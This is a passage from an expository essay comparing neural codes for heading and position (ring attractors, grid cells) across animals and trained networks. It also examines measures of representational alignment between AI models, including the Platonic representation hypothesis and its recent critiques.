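Having to remember a heading constrains the circuit further, but more than one design could still work. A brain could store how far north and how far east it faces in two separate circuits and update both with every turn. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues describe a network of this kind that can represent every heading. They exclude it because nothing ties the two values together, so noise can push the pair off the circle of values that correspond to headings. A ring attractor is thus one good way to remember a heading with noisy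 neurons, but this doesn't show that every compass needs one.

They also try to derive the connections. They assume that the circuit works equally well in every direction, so the weight between two neurons can depend only on how far apart they are on the ring. Any pattern of activity round the ring is a sum of waves with one peak, two peaks and so on. The weights must sustain the waves that carry the heading, but any other wave they sustain carries only noise. With limited total activity, the best choice is to keep the single-peaked wave and suppress the rest, which gives cosine weights. In the eight-neuron example, these weights keep two of eight independent kinds of variation, so only a quarter of the variance of random noise passes through.

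The theory's fit to real animals is mixed. Counts of the paths between the locust's compass neurons follow a cosine closely. The fly's synapse counts are too variable to distinguish a cosine from other shapes, and Kim and colleagues' experiments favoured a different pattern, although cosine weights could fit some of their results under other assumptions. A cosine-shaped patch of activity should be 180 degrees wide at half its height. The zebrafish's patch, at about 167 degrees, is closer to this than the fly's, at about 80 to 90, even though the theory was written for insects. One reason may be that the theory minimises noise, while the model of the fly's circuit gives up some resistance to noise for speed.

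Even a good fit would not prove that natural selection chose the weights. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues also show that a simple learning rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, can produce them. If the activity is already roughly cosine-shaped and the animal faces every direction equally often, the average product of two neurons' activities is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\cos(\theta-\theta_n)\cos(\theta-\theta_m)\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\theta_n-\theta_m).$$

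Two lineages could arrive at similar patterns of connection weights because they learn in similar ways from the same geometry, with few genes specifying the details.

The theory's explanation for the number eight also relies on development. The equations work for other numbers of neurons, but powers of two are the easiest to produce by repeated cell division. Eight is the smallest power of two that works, because two neurons can represent only one axis, and with four the cosine weights split the network into two unconnected pairs. This plausibly explains why insects have eight units, but they inherited that arrangement from a common ancestor, so its presence in many species adds little support. A compass does not require the arrangement, since zebrafish have a compass without it.

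Moths and butterflies offer a better test of whether the ring is necessary. Their ellipsoid body is almost straight and their bridge is split down the middle, so they can't close the ring the way flies or locusts do. Pisokas and colleagues conclude that these insects either close it some other way or don't need to. Seelig and Jayaraman mention recordings from butterflies that show a map of polarised light, a cue to the sun's position, so butterflies have some sort of compass. A butterfly that could keep track of full turns in darkness without a closed ring would be an exception to the idea that the task requires one, but a butterfly that lost its heading whenever the light went out would not, because it wouldn't be doing the same task.

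## Grid codes in mammals and in trained networks

An animal that has to find its way home in the dark must keep track of both its direction and how far it has travelled. Working out one's position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration. Desert ants do this well enough to wander more than 1,000 metres over featureless salt pans and then return to the nest in a straight line (Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone, 2025, *The Map's Design*).

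Mammals seem to do this with grid cells, which researchers discovered in rats about 20 years ago. These cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where the brain forms memories of places. As a rat crosses a floor, a grid cell fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The hippocampus has place cells, each of which typically fires at a single spot in a small enclosure.

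*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes how grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other, so that together they cover the floor. A rodent has only a handful of modules, each with its own spacing. Other cells fire on the same lattice, but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the leading model, these cells pass activity to the grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the direction of travel, much as turning signals move the patch of activity around a fly's compass.

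Experiments support a role for grid cells in path integration. When researchers disrupted the grid cells of mice but left other spatial cells intact, the mice got worse at path integration. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that the lattice shifted to line up with an important object while mice performed such a task, and that drift in the direction the cells encoded predicted which way the mouse would head for home.

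### How several grids specify one position

A single grid cell fires in many places, so an animal's location can't be worked out from that cell alone, but it can be worked out from several modules together. In a hypothetical corridor with numbered positions, three modules have grids that repeat every three, four and five positions. Each module has one cell for each position in its cycle, numbered from zero, and only one of its cells fires at a time.

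| Position | Active cell, spacing 3 | Active cell, spacing 4 | Active cell, spacing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 83 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The combination for position 23 does not recur until position 83, so 12 cells distinguish $3 \times 4 \times 5 = 60$ positions. Distinguishing the same positions with place cells that each fire at only one would take 60 cells.

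The table also shows why a regular lattice helps with path integration. A step forward advances each module by one cell, wherever the animal is. If the 12 cells fired at irregular positions, their combinations could still identify places, but the brain would have to learn the effect of a step separately for each place.

In this example, a small error in one module can cause a large error in position. If the last module is wrong by one cell at position 23, the combination becomes 2, 3, 4, which stands for position 59. A nested code reduces this risk. Its largest grid completes only one cycle over the whole range, and each smaller grid locates the animal more precisely within the area given by the previous one.

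### The predicted ratio between grid scales

Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, asked which spacings would let a nested code work with the fewest neurons. A simplified version of the calculation supposes that each spacing is $r$ times the next smaller one. On a flat floor, each module then has to distinguish about $r^2$ areas, which takes a number of neurons proportional to $r^2$. If the whole range is $R$ times as wide as the finest detail, the animal needs $\ln R/\ln r$ modules. The total number of neurons is therefore

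$$N \propto \frac{r^2}{\ln r}\,\ln R,$$

which is smallest when $r = \sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$. For more realistic neurons, Wei and colleagues predicted a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7. They also predicted that the lattice should be triangular.

The measured averages fall in the same range. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* reports averages from 1.4 to 1.7 in different studies, although individual pairs of modules have ratios from 1.2 to 2.0.

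This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. By the formula above, a ratio of 1.4 or 2 takes only 6 or 7 per cent more neurons than the ideal, so selection would favour 1.65 only weakly. *An efficient coding theory for a dynamic trajectory predicts non-uniform allocation* notes that other theories have predicted ratios from 1.44 to 1.65, depending on their assumptions. Researchers had also measured the ratios before Wei and colleagues derived theirs. Dorrell and Whittington doubt that the ratio is constant, because recording several modules at once is difficult and a developmental model with varying ratios also seems to fit the data.

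A larger limitation is that the calculation assumes a grid code and then finds the best spacings for it. To find out when a grid is the best code, Dorrell and Whittington optimised simulated neurons without building a grid in. With enough neurons to give every position its own cell, ordinary place cells always won. With fewer neurons, the result depended on the demands:

| | Simple (linear) measure of how well the code separates places | More flexible (nonlinear) measure |
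|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several irregular fields |
| Path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

The spots where a grid cell fires are called its fields. Grid cells can be the most efficient code for position that also supports path integration, though they are not the most efficient code overall.

That result depends on how the model defines path integration. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), the theory behind the comparison, requires that

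$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the pattern of activity at position $x$ and $W(\Delta x)$ is a set of connection weights for the movement $\Delta x$. The same weights must work at every position, which forces the code to consist of a few regular waves. A brain that updated its position differently in different places, or kept position in some other form, would not have to meet this condition.

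### Mammals probably count as one case

*Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* lists reports of grid cells in rats, mice, bats, non-human primates and humans. Some of the human evidence comes from brain imaging, which can't show a single cell's lattice. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* notes that researchers often describe the imaging results as evidence of "grid cell-like representations".

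All these animals are mammals with an entorhinal cortex, and the simplest explanation is that they inherited grid cells from a common ancestor. *The self-organization of grid cells in 3D* interprets the similarity between rodents and bats as a sign of shared neural machinery. Even if the lattice arose more than once, it arose in the same inherited brain region. These species are good evidence that grid cells have lasted a long time, but they count as only one case in the argument from convergence.

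Comparing mammals can still show which features a grid doesn't need. Rodents have a strong brain rhythm called theta, which runs at several cycles a second, and one family of models produced the grid's lattice from interference between such rhythms. In 2011, Yartsev and colleagues reported grid cells in Egyptian fruit bats, which have no continuous theta. Yet removing theta in rodents disrupts their grids. *Theta Oscillations Gate the Transmission of Reliable Sequences* suggests that bats might have grids without it because their entorhinal cortex receives stronger input. So a mammal can have a grid without continuous theta, though the rodent circuit may need it.

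Several theories predicted that the flat lattice was a slice through a regular three-dimensional one, like oranges stacked in a crate. To test this, Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2021), in *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded 125 cells from four bats flying around a room. They compared each of the 66 cells that had at least ten fields with about three million versions of the two densest lattices. Three cells fitted one type and none fitted the other, which is no more than chance would produce. But in 14 of the 66, the distances between neighbouring fields were significantly more regular than expected by chance.

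Ginosar and colleagues could explain both results with one model, which treats fields as particles that repel each other when close and attract each other when further apart. The particles settle into a triangular lattice on a flat surface and into a less orderly arrangement in a volume. The fields of rats climbing through a three-dimensional maze were even less orderly, and *New Approaches to 3D Vision* describes them as consistent with a random arrangement.

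More recent recordings suggest that flying bats may have a lattice after all. *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* (Qi and Yartsev, 2026) found that individual flight paths mostly lie on flat planes, both in the wild and in the laboratory, and that a triangular lattice on the plane of flight described the firing of single cells well. Fields from flights on many different planes might look disordered when plotted together in one volume, which could reconcile the two studies. In that case, bats treat each flight as two-dimensional and use a two-dimensional code for it, so their grids provide little evidence about what a truly three-dimensional task would require.

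### Codes for position in birds, fish and insects

Birds are the most useful comparison, because many of them navigate well and they have no layered cortex. *An entorhinal-like region in food-caching birds* (Applegate, Gutnichenko and colleagues, 2023) traced brain connections in chickadees, which remember where they have hidden many food items. It found a region beside the hippocampus with much the same connections as the entorhinal cortex. In the related tufted titmouse, some cells in this region responded to borders, head direction and speed.

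Of the 405 titmouse cells in this region that fired at particular places, 258 had more than one field. None passed the standard test for a grid. The fields were irregular, even though the birds were hopping on a flat floor. Applegate and colleagues conclude that the region can function without a regular lattice. The irregular fields resemble the code that Dorrell and Whittington found to be best when path integration is not required. The birds were foraging for seeds, and nobody tested whether they could keep track of their position without landmarks, so they may not have been doing the task that grids are thought to support.

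The evidence from other birds doesn't establish that they have grid cells. Hough (2022), in *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation*, has a category for "pattern, grid, and boundary cells" in pigeons, but this category mixes several kinds of firing, so it isn't evidence of a triangular lattice. Even if birds do have grid cells, these might not have evolved independently of those in mammals. *Distance estimation in the goldfish (Carassius auratus)* notes that similar circuits in mammals, birds and reptiles suggest that their common ancestor already had something like a hippocampus.

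Fish have other kinds of cells that respond to position. *Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon encode spatial information* describes goldfish cells whose activity depends on how close the fish is to the edges of its surroundings. The lack of reported grid cells in fish means little so far, because recordings from freely moving adult fish have sampled under 1 per cent of the cells in the brain region that would contain the counterpart of the hippocampus, according to *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon*.

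Insects are more of a problem for the claim that path integration requires a grid. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes a model, based on the anatomy of the bee's brain, in which the insect stores only a vector, the distance and direction between itself and its nest. Cells with different preferred directions add up the distance travelled in their own direction. If cell $i$ prefers the direction $\theta_i$, its total after a series of movements of length $d$ in directions $\theta$ is

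$$m_i = \sum d\cos(\theta - \theta_i).$$

Suppose a bee flies 3 metres north and then 4 metres east from its nest. The cells for north, east, south and west hold 3, 4, −3 and −4, relative to their resting level. The cell for north-east holds 4.95. These values fit a cosine whose height, 5, is the bee's distance from the nest in metres, and whose peak, 53 degrees east of north, is the bee's direction from the nest. To get home, it flies the opposite way. As Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues explain, adding two such cosine patterns cell by cell gives the pattern for the sum of the two vectors.

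An insect could also remember several places this way. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports 15 to 20 cells in each half of the bumblebee's brain that match the anatomy predicted for storing vectors. Some tasks need less than a full vector. Flies following a smell store the direction of the plume but not their distance from it, according to *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*.

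Nobody has yet confirmed every part of the bee model, but if it is roughly right, an animal can path-integrate without a grid. Keeping a vector to the nest is a simpler task than giving every place in an area its own code, so a grid might still be necessary for the harder task. The claim would then apply only to animals that need such a map, have few neurons to spare for it, and update it by the same rule everywhere.

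### Grid units in trained networks

Artificial networks seemed to offer the independent cases that animals lack. In 2018 two teams trained recurrent networks on navigation. The units in these networks feed signals back to one another, which lets the network retain a memory. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), trained a network to report its coordinates from its movements. Some units developed grids, though these were often square, and others fired in parallel bands. Banino and colleagues trained a larger system to navigate and found units with roughly grid-like activity in one layer. Dorrell and Whittington mention a concern that those units are no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, so comparison with a null model is as important here as it is for skulls.

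Training settings affected the shape of the grids. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) describes grids in a network that navigated by vision and had no memory, so it could not have been path-integrating. The grids were hexagonal (another name for the triangular lattice) only when the network learned slowly and under a strict limit on the size of each adjustment. Faster learning gave four-sided grids.

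Sorscher and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids more reliably by training networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells. Each cell had a difference-of-Gaussians field, a central peak surrounded by a ring of suppression. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022) that the grids depended on such choices. With more realistic place cells, the grids usually failed to appear.

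Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the choice of training target matters. Fields with a ring of suppression favour patterns that repeat at one spacing, so the target already contains a preferred scale. Forbidding negative activity then turns a square lattice into a hexagonal one. Sorscher and colleagues' reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, drew at least two further rebuttals from Schaeffer and colleagues. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for fine-tuning a decisive objection, because the brain could use the right settings. They are more worried about the target, since real place cells fit a plain peak better than one with a ring around it.

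That defence works for a model of the rat's brain, but it doesn't support the claim that grids are necessary. If grids appear only under certain settings, and networks with other settings also path-integrate well, the task doesn't force a grid.

Later networks developed grids without the disputed target. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues themselves trained one that developed several modules with aligned axes. It was trained to keep different places distinct and preserve short distances while limiting its total activity. In other experiments, networks trained only to encode position developed hexagonal grids in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, a pattern no one has observed in animals. When researchers added path integration, the grids lined up as they do in a real module. This is the best evidence from networks because it compares similar systems with and without the task of path integration.

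Some of these networks don't use their grid units to path-integrate. Two teams found that units with band-like activity did the path integration, and that the networks could still do it without the grid units. Chu and colleagues explain in a 2025 analysis that the network splits movement on a plane into two directions and tracks each with a ring attractor. It then builds a grid from the results because the training objective rewards having one. In mice, by contrast, disrupting the grid cells impairs path integration.

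Animals may also acquire their grids differently from networks. The activity of a module of grid cells forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because moving one grid spacing in either of two directions returns the activity to the same state. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, report that this structure appears before young animals navigate. Unlike the networks, an animal therefore does not have to learn it by practising the task.

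Newer models still depend on their designers' choices. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) trained a network to predict what it would sense next and calls the resulting hexagonal pattern "a convergent solution", but the network's designers had taken inspiration from the mammalian system. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) found that connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells was not enough to produce both together. Researchers looking for grids can keep changing a design until they appear, so published networks with grids are a biased sample, like a list of only the lineages that evolved a lens.

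### How grids compare with eyes and compasses

Grid cells are weaker evidence that a task forces a structure than camera eyes or ring-shaped codes for heading are. Each of those seems to have evolved at least twice, and physics or geometry explains much of their form. Grid cells have only one known origin, in mammals, and insects seem to path-integrate without them.

The theory of grid cells is more detailed than the theory of most other structures, and it explains why modules have aligned lattices. It supports the conditional claim that a grid is the best of the codes tested for a path-integrating map of a flat surface with few neurons. A triangular grid in a titmouse would be weaker evidence for this claim than it might seem, and much weaker than a grid in an octopus or an insect, because birds and mammals may have inherited the same brain region.

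## Measuring whether trained networks share representations

Researchers can compare the grid units in trained networks with a rat's grid cells fairly easily, because they know to look for a triangular lattice. They don't know what pattern to look for in most of a network's activity, so to test whether two networks represent things alike, they give both the same inputs and measure how similar the resulting activity is. This similarity is called representational alignment.

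Researchers usually compare one layer of each network at a time. A layer of $d$ neurons turns each input into a list of $d$ numbers, so $n$ inputs give a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The rows of two such tables correspond because they stand for the same inputs, but the columns do not, since the twelfth neuron in one network has no special connection to the twelfth in another. Most measures therefore check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities".

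### What each measure ignores

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables, after subtracting each neuron's average from its column. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It compares the similarity of every pair of inputs in one network with the similarity of the same pair in the other, and runs from 0 to 1. If each network has only one neuron, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two.

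Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F,$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in both networks, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

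One-to-one neuron matching pairs each neuron in one network with a distinct neuron in the other, so that paired neurons respond as similarly as possible, and measures how strongly they correlate. The search for universal neurons in GPT-2 used a looser version in which several neurons could have the same match.

| Measure | What has to agree | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | Rotation, reflection and overall scale |
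| Procrustes distance | Positions of all the inputs | Rotation and reflection |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which inputs are closest to which | Any change that leaves the neighbours the same |
| One-to-one matching | Responses of individual neurons | The order of the neurons |

Suppose one neuron in network A responds to an object's size and another to its brightness, and the two properties vary independently and by equal amounts. In network B, one neuron responds to their sum and the other to their difference. B's activations are A's activations rotated, reflected and rescaled, so CKA is 1, the maximum. But the best one-to-one matching of neurons gives correlations of only 0.71, because each neuron in B responds to both properties.

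Measures can also disagree about whether the points themselves are arranged alike. Here are six inputs to two invented networks with one neuron each:

| Input | Activity in A | Nearest in A | Activity in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −12 | Dog | −12 | Wolf |
| Dog | −11 | Cat | −9 | Wolf |
| Wolf | −9 | Dog | −11 | Cat |
| Car | 9 | Van | 11 | Truck |
| Van | 11 | Truck | 9 | Car |
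| Truck | 12 | Van | 12 | Car |

The products of the two activities add up to 684, and the squares add up to 692 in each network, so

$$\text{CKA} = \left(\frac{684}{692}\right)^2 \approx 0.98.$$

The networks look almost identical by this measure, because both separate animals from vehicles and that difference dominates the calculation. But no input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is zero.

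Nearest-neighbour overlap can also be high when CKA is low. Suppose three tight pairs of inputs sit at −1, 0 and 1 in one network and at 1, −3 and 2 in another. In both networks, every input's nearest neighbour is the other input in its pair, so the overlap is 1, but CKA is only about 0.04.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim about alignment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hypothesised that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the model that networks supposedly converge to describes the world that casts them.

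Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and measured how much the models' nearest neighbours overlapped. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

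The highest overlap was about 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of each input's ten neighbours. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours per input, since the ten are drawn from 1,023 other inputs. The similarity is therefore well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. They also accepted that two networks cannot arrive at the same representation if one receives information the other doesn't.

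### Scores that rise without shared learning

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two features of large models raise common scores even when the models have nothing in common. One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. For neurons that produce independent random noise, CKA comes to roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons in each network, noise scores about 0.5. With eight times as many neurons as inputs, the highest ratio in the comparison, it scores about 0.89. Random points in a high-dimensional space lie almost at right angles to each other, so in both networks each input resembles only itself, and the two sets of similarities match. Real neurons are correlated, which reduces the inflation, but it still grows with width. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level,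 $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on the number of neurons.

The other feature is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. By chance alone, the highest of 1,600 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

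The null model in Gröger and colleagues' correction keeps both networks' activity but shuffles which caption goes with which picture. This destroys any real correspondence and leaves width and depth unchanged. They use the same shuffle for every layer, search again for the highest score, and repeat the process many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5 per cent of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

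$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 falls to 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5. The simulations in the whale-ear study lacked this kind of repeated search.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again with 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on Procrustes distance. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

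However, this test is easy to pass. The shuffled networks have no relationship, so any two networks that both separate animals from vehicles should pass.

### How local is the agreement?

Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a collection of 1,024 inputs, so they may not be very similar to the input being tested. The nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car, for example, may just be the only other vehicles in the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original pictures as test cases but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours found by one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so having more candidates does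 not alone explain the drop.

In a large collection, a vision model may match an image of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently, which would make the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local a coarse one.

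In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object to the word "local" for another reason. Unlike nearest-neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these two differences, they connected all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks shared. After calibration, this agreement also tended to rise with model capacity. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

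I think the evidence on distances is more convincing than the evidence on scale. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Measuring agreement on the tree therefore partly repeats the measurement of agreement on nearest neighbours.

### Do newer models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. Among models that outperformed the strongest original one on tests of knowledge and reasoning, alignment with vision models levelled off. On two older tests, which are closer to plain text prediction, the upward trend partly continued.

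The captions explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. The correlation between alignment and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so a caption's content seems to matter more than its length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics problems. These results could still be consistent with the levelling off, because a correlation across old and new models can remain positive after the newest ones have stopped improving.

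Herbst and colleagues also report that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap score above 0.3. That is higher than the score for CLIP, a model trained specifically to match pictures with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 that two vision models or two language models reach.

Quanta Magazine reports that Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases where it may be absent, because science looks for universals. Focusing on convergence is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but testing the hypothesis also requires counting any cases where networks fail to converge.

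### Likeness across layers and during training

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) examined where and when alignment appears within networks in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. Their main experiments used four convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters. They trained copies of each from different random starting weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the copies layer by layer.

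Alignment was highest in the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, and declined with depth. Untrained networks were also somewhat alike, presumably because they shared a design and received the same pictures. In the first half of the layers, training raised the average Procrustes-based score by 145 per cent, so untrained networks already had about two fifths of the final score. In the second half, training raised it by 494 per cent, so they had only about a sixth. Comparison with a shuffled null model would not reveal the similarity between untrained networks, because shuffling removes that too.

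Herbst and colleagues found that vision and language models, by contrast, align mainly in their later layers. A picture and its caption share no edges or letters, so their representations can match only after the networks have extracted something about the meaning.

How networks resemble each other also depends on their design. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one convolutional network's activity, the one-to-one matching score fell. In the smallest network, the highest score of any layer dropped from 0.72 to 0.58. These networks therefore share some individual neurons as well as an overall geometry. The rotation made no difference in vision transformers, which use attention. Separately trained copies had similar geometry but shared no more neurons than expected by chance.

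Nearly all the alignment appeared during the first epoch, or pass through the training images, long before the networks reached their best accuracy. Similarly, alignment between small language models peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion. Kapoor and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that networks become alike because few solutions perform well. However, an epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million images, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task, and they did not measure when within that epoch the alignment arose. They also warn that their measures may miss subtle changes later in training.

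The networks were less alike when the researchers showed them unfamiliar images from 17 altered sets, such as photographs redrawn in other styles. The early layers remained about as similar as before, but the later layers diverged, especially on the sets where the networks made the most mistakes. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports a comparable result for outputs. Networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on new ones.

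### Alignment without better performance

Networks that perform better are not always more alike. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, showed this with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two layers, does only linear calculations and learns a linear rule from noisy examples. They trained two copies on separate sets of examples and derived the correlation $\rho$ between their representations. If $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and $S$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise,

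$$\rho = \frac{S}{S + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}} \;\; (\alpha>1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha S}{S + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \;\; (\alpha<1).$$

The table gives the results for $S = 5$, with the standard formula for such a network's error on new inputs. The network would get an error of 1 by always guessing the average.

| Examples per input dimension | Alignment | Error, relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|
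| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Networks with 0.9 examples per dimension have more than twice the error of those with 0.2, yet are almost twice as aligned. At exactly one example per dimension, alignment falls to zero and the error grows without limit. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. Umar and Laio also found a dip in alignment near the threshold in nonlinear networks and in a convolutional network that classified photographs.

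I find their further comparison, between networks trained with different amounts of noise, less persuasive. When there are more examples than dimensions, a stronger signal raises alignment but leaves the absolute error unchanged. However, the error relative to the signal, $e$, does fall, and the formula reduces to $\rho = 1/(1+e)$, so alignment follows performance exactly in this range. Alignment does not follow performance this way when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as the first three rows of the table show.

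### A procedure for comparing networks

1. Choose the invariance, meaning the differences that the measure should ignore, before looking at any scores. A claim that networks share neurons needs one-to-one matching. A claim that they group inputs in the same way needs only nearest-neighbour overlap, with the number of neighbours and the size of the collection stated.
2. Calibrate against a null model. Shuffle the correspondence between inputs and repeat the whole analysis each time, including any search for the best layers. Score untrained networks of the same design as well, to see how much of the likeness existed before training. Two networks trained on the same kind of data give a realistic upper reference point.
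3. Test on unfamiliar inputs, and on collections large enough to contain close alternatives. Networks may agree about a thousand ordinary photographs and disagree about redrawn ones, or about which of a million pictures is most similar.
4. Report several measures for all the layers, including the results that disagree. If CKA is high and neighbour overlap is low, as with the six animals and vehicles, the networks may share broad categories but little of the detail within them.

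## Are separately trained networks independent cases?

Likeness between two networks is evidence about their task only if they did not get it from something else they share. Networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor, but they may have almost everything else in common:

- the data, since many vision models learn from the same photographs and many language models from overlapping collections of web text;
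- the architecture, or design of the network;
- the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training;
- the objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, such as accuracy at predicting the next word;
- other networks' outputs, if developers train one network on text that another produced.

A fine-tuned network even has an ancestor, because its training starts from the weights of an already trained network. Similarities between the two are closer to homology than to convergence.

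### How much ten runs are worth

Suppose a researcher trains $n$ networks and measures how strongly some feature appears in each. If every measurement has the variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the correlation $\rho$, their average has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right].$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent measurements would have the variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent runs that the $n$ runs are worth:

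$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten seeds of one design with a correlation of 0.5 count as $10/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 1.8 independent runs. A thousand such seeds would count as fewer than two. Ten different designs with a correlation of 0.1 would count as about 5.3.

These correlations are only examples, but the formula shows why extra seeds soon stop helping. Training with ten seeds tests whether the random start matters, but it can't show whether a structure comes from the task or from the design, because all ten networks share the same design.

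### Why networks could be better evidence than animals

Researchers can retrain a network from the start, changing only the data or only the optimiser, and record every run in which the structure fails to appear. Biologists can do something similar with bacteria, as Lenski's laboratory did with twelve populations of *E. coli*, but they cannot rerun the evolution of a complex organ such as the eye.

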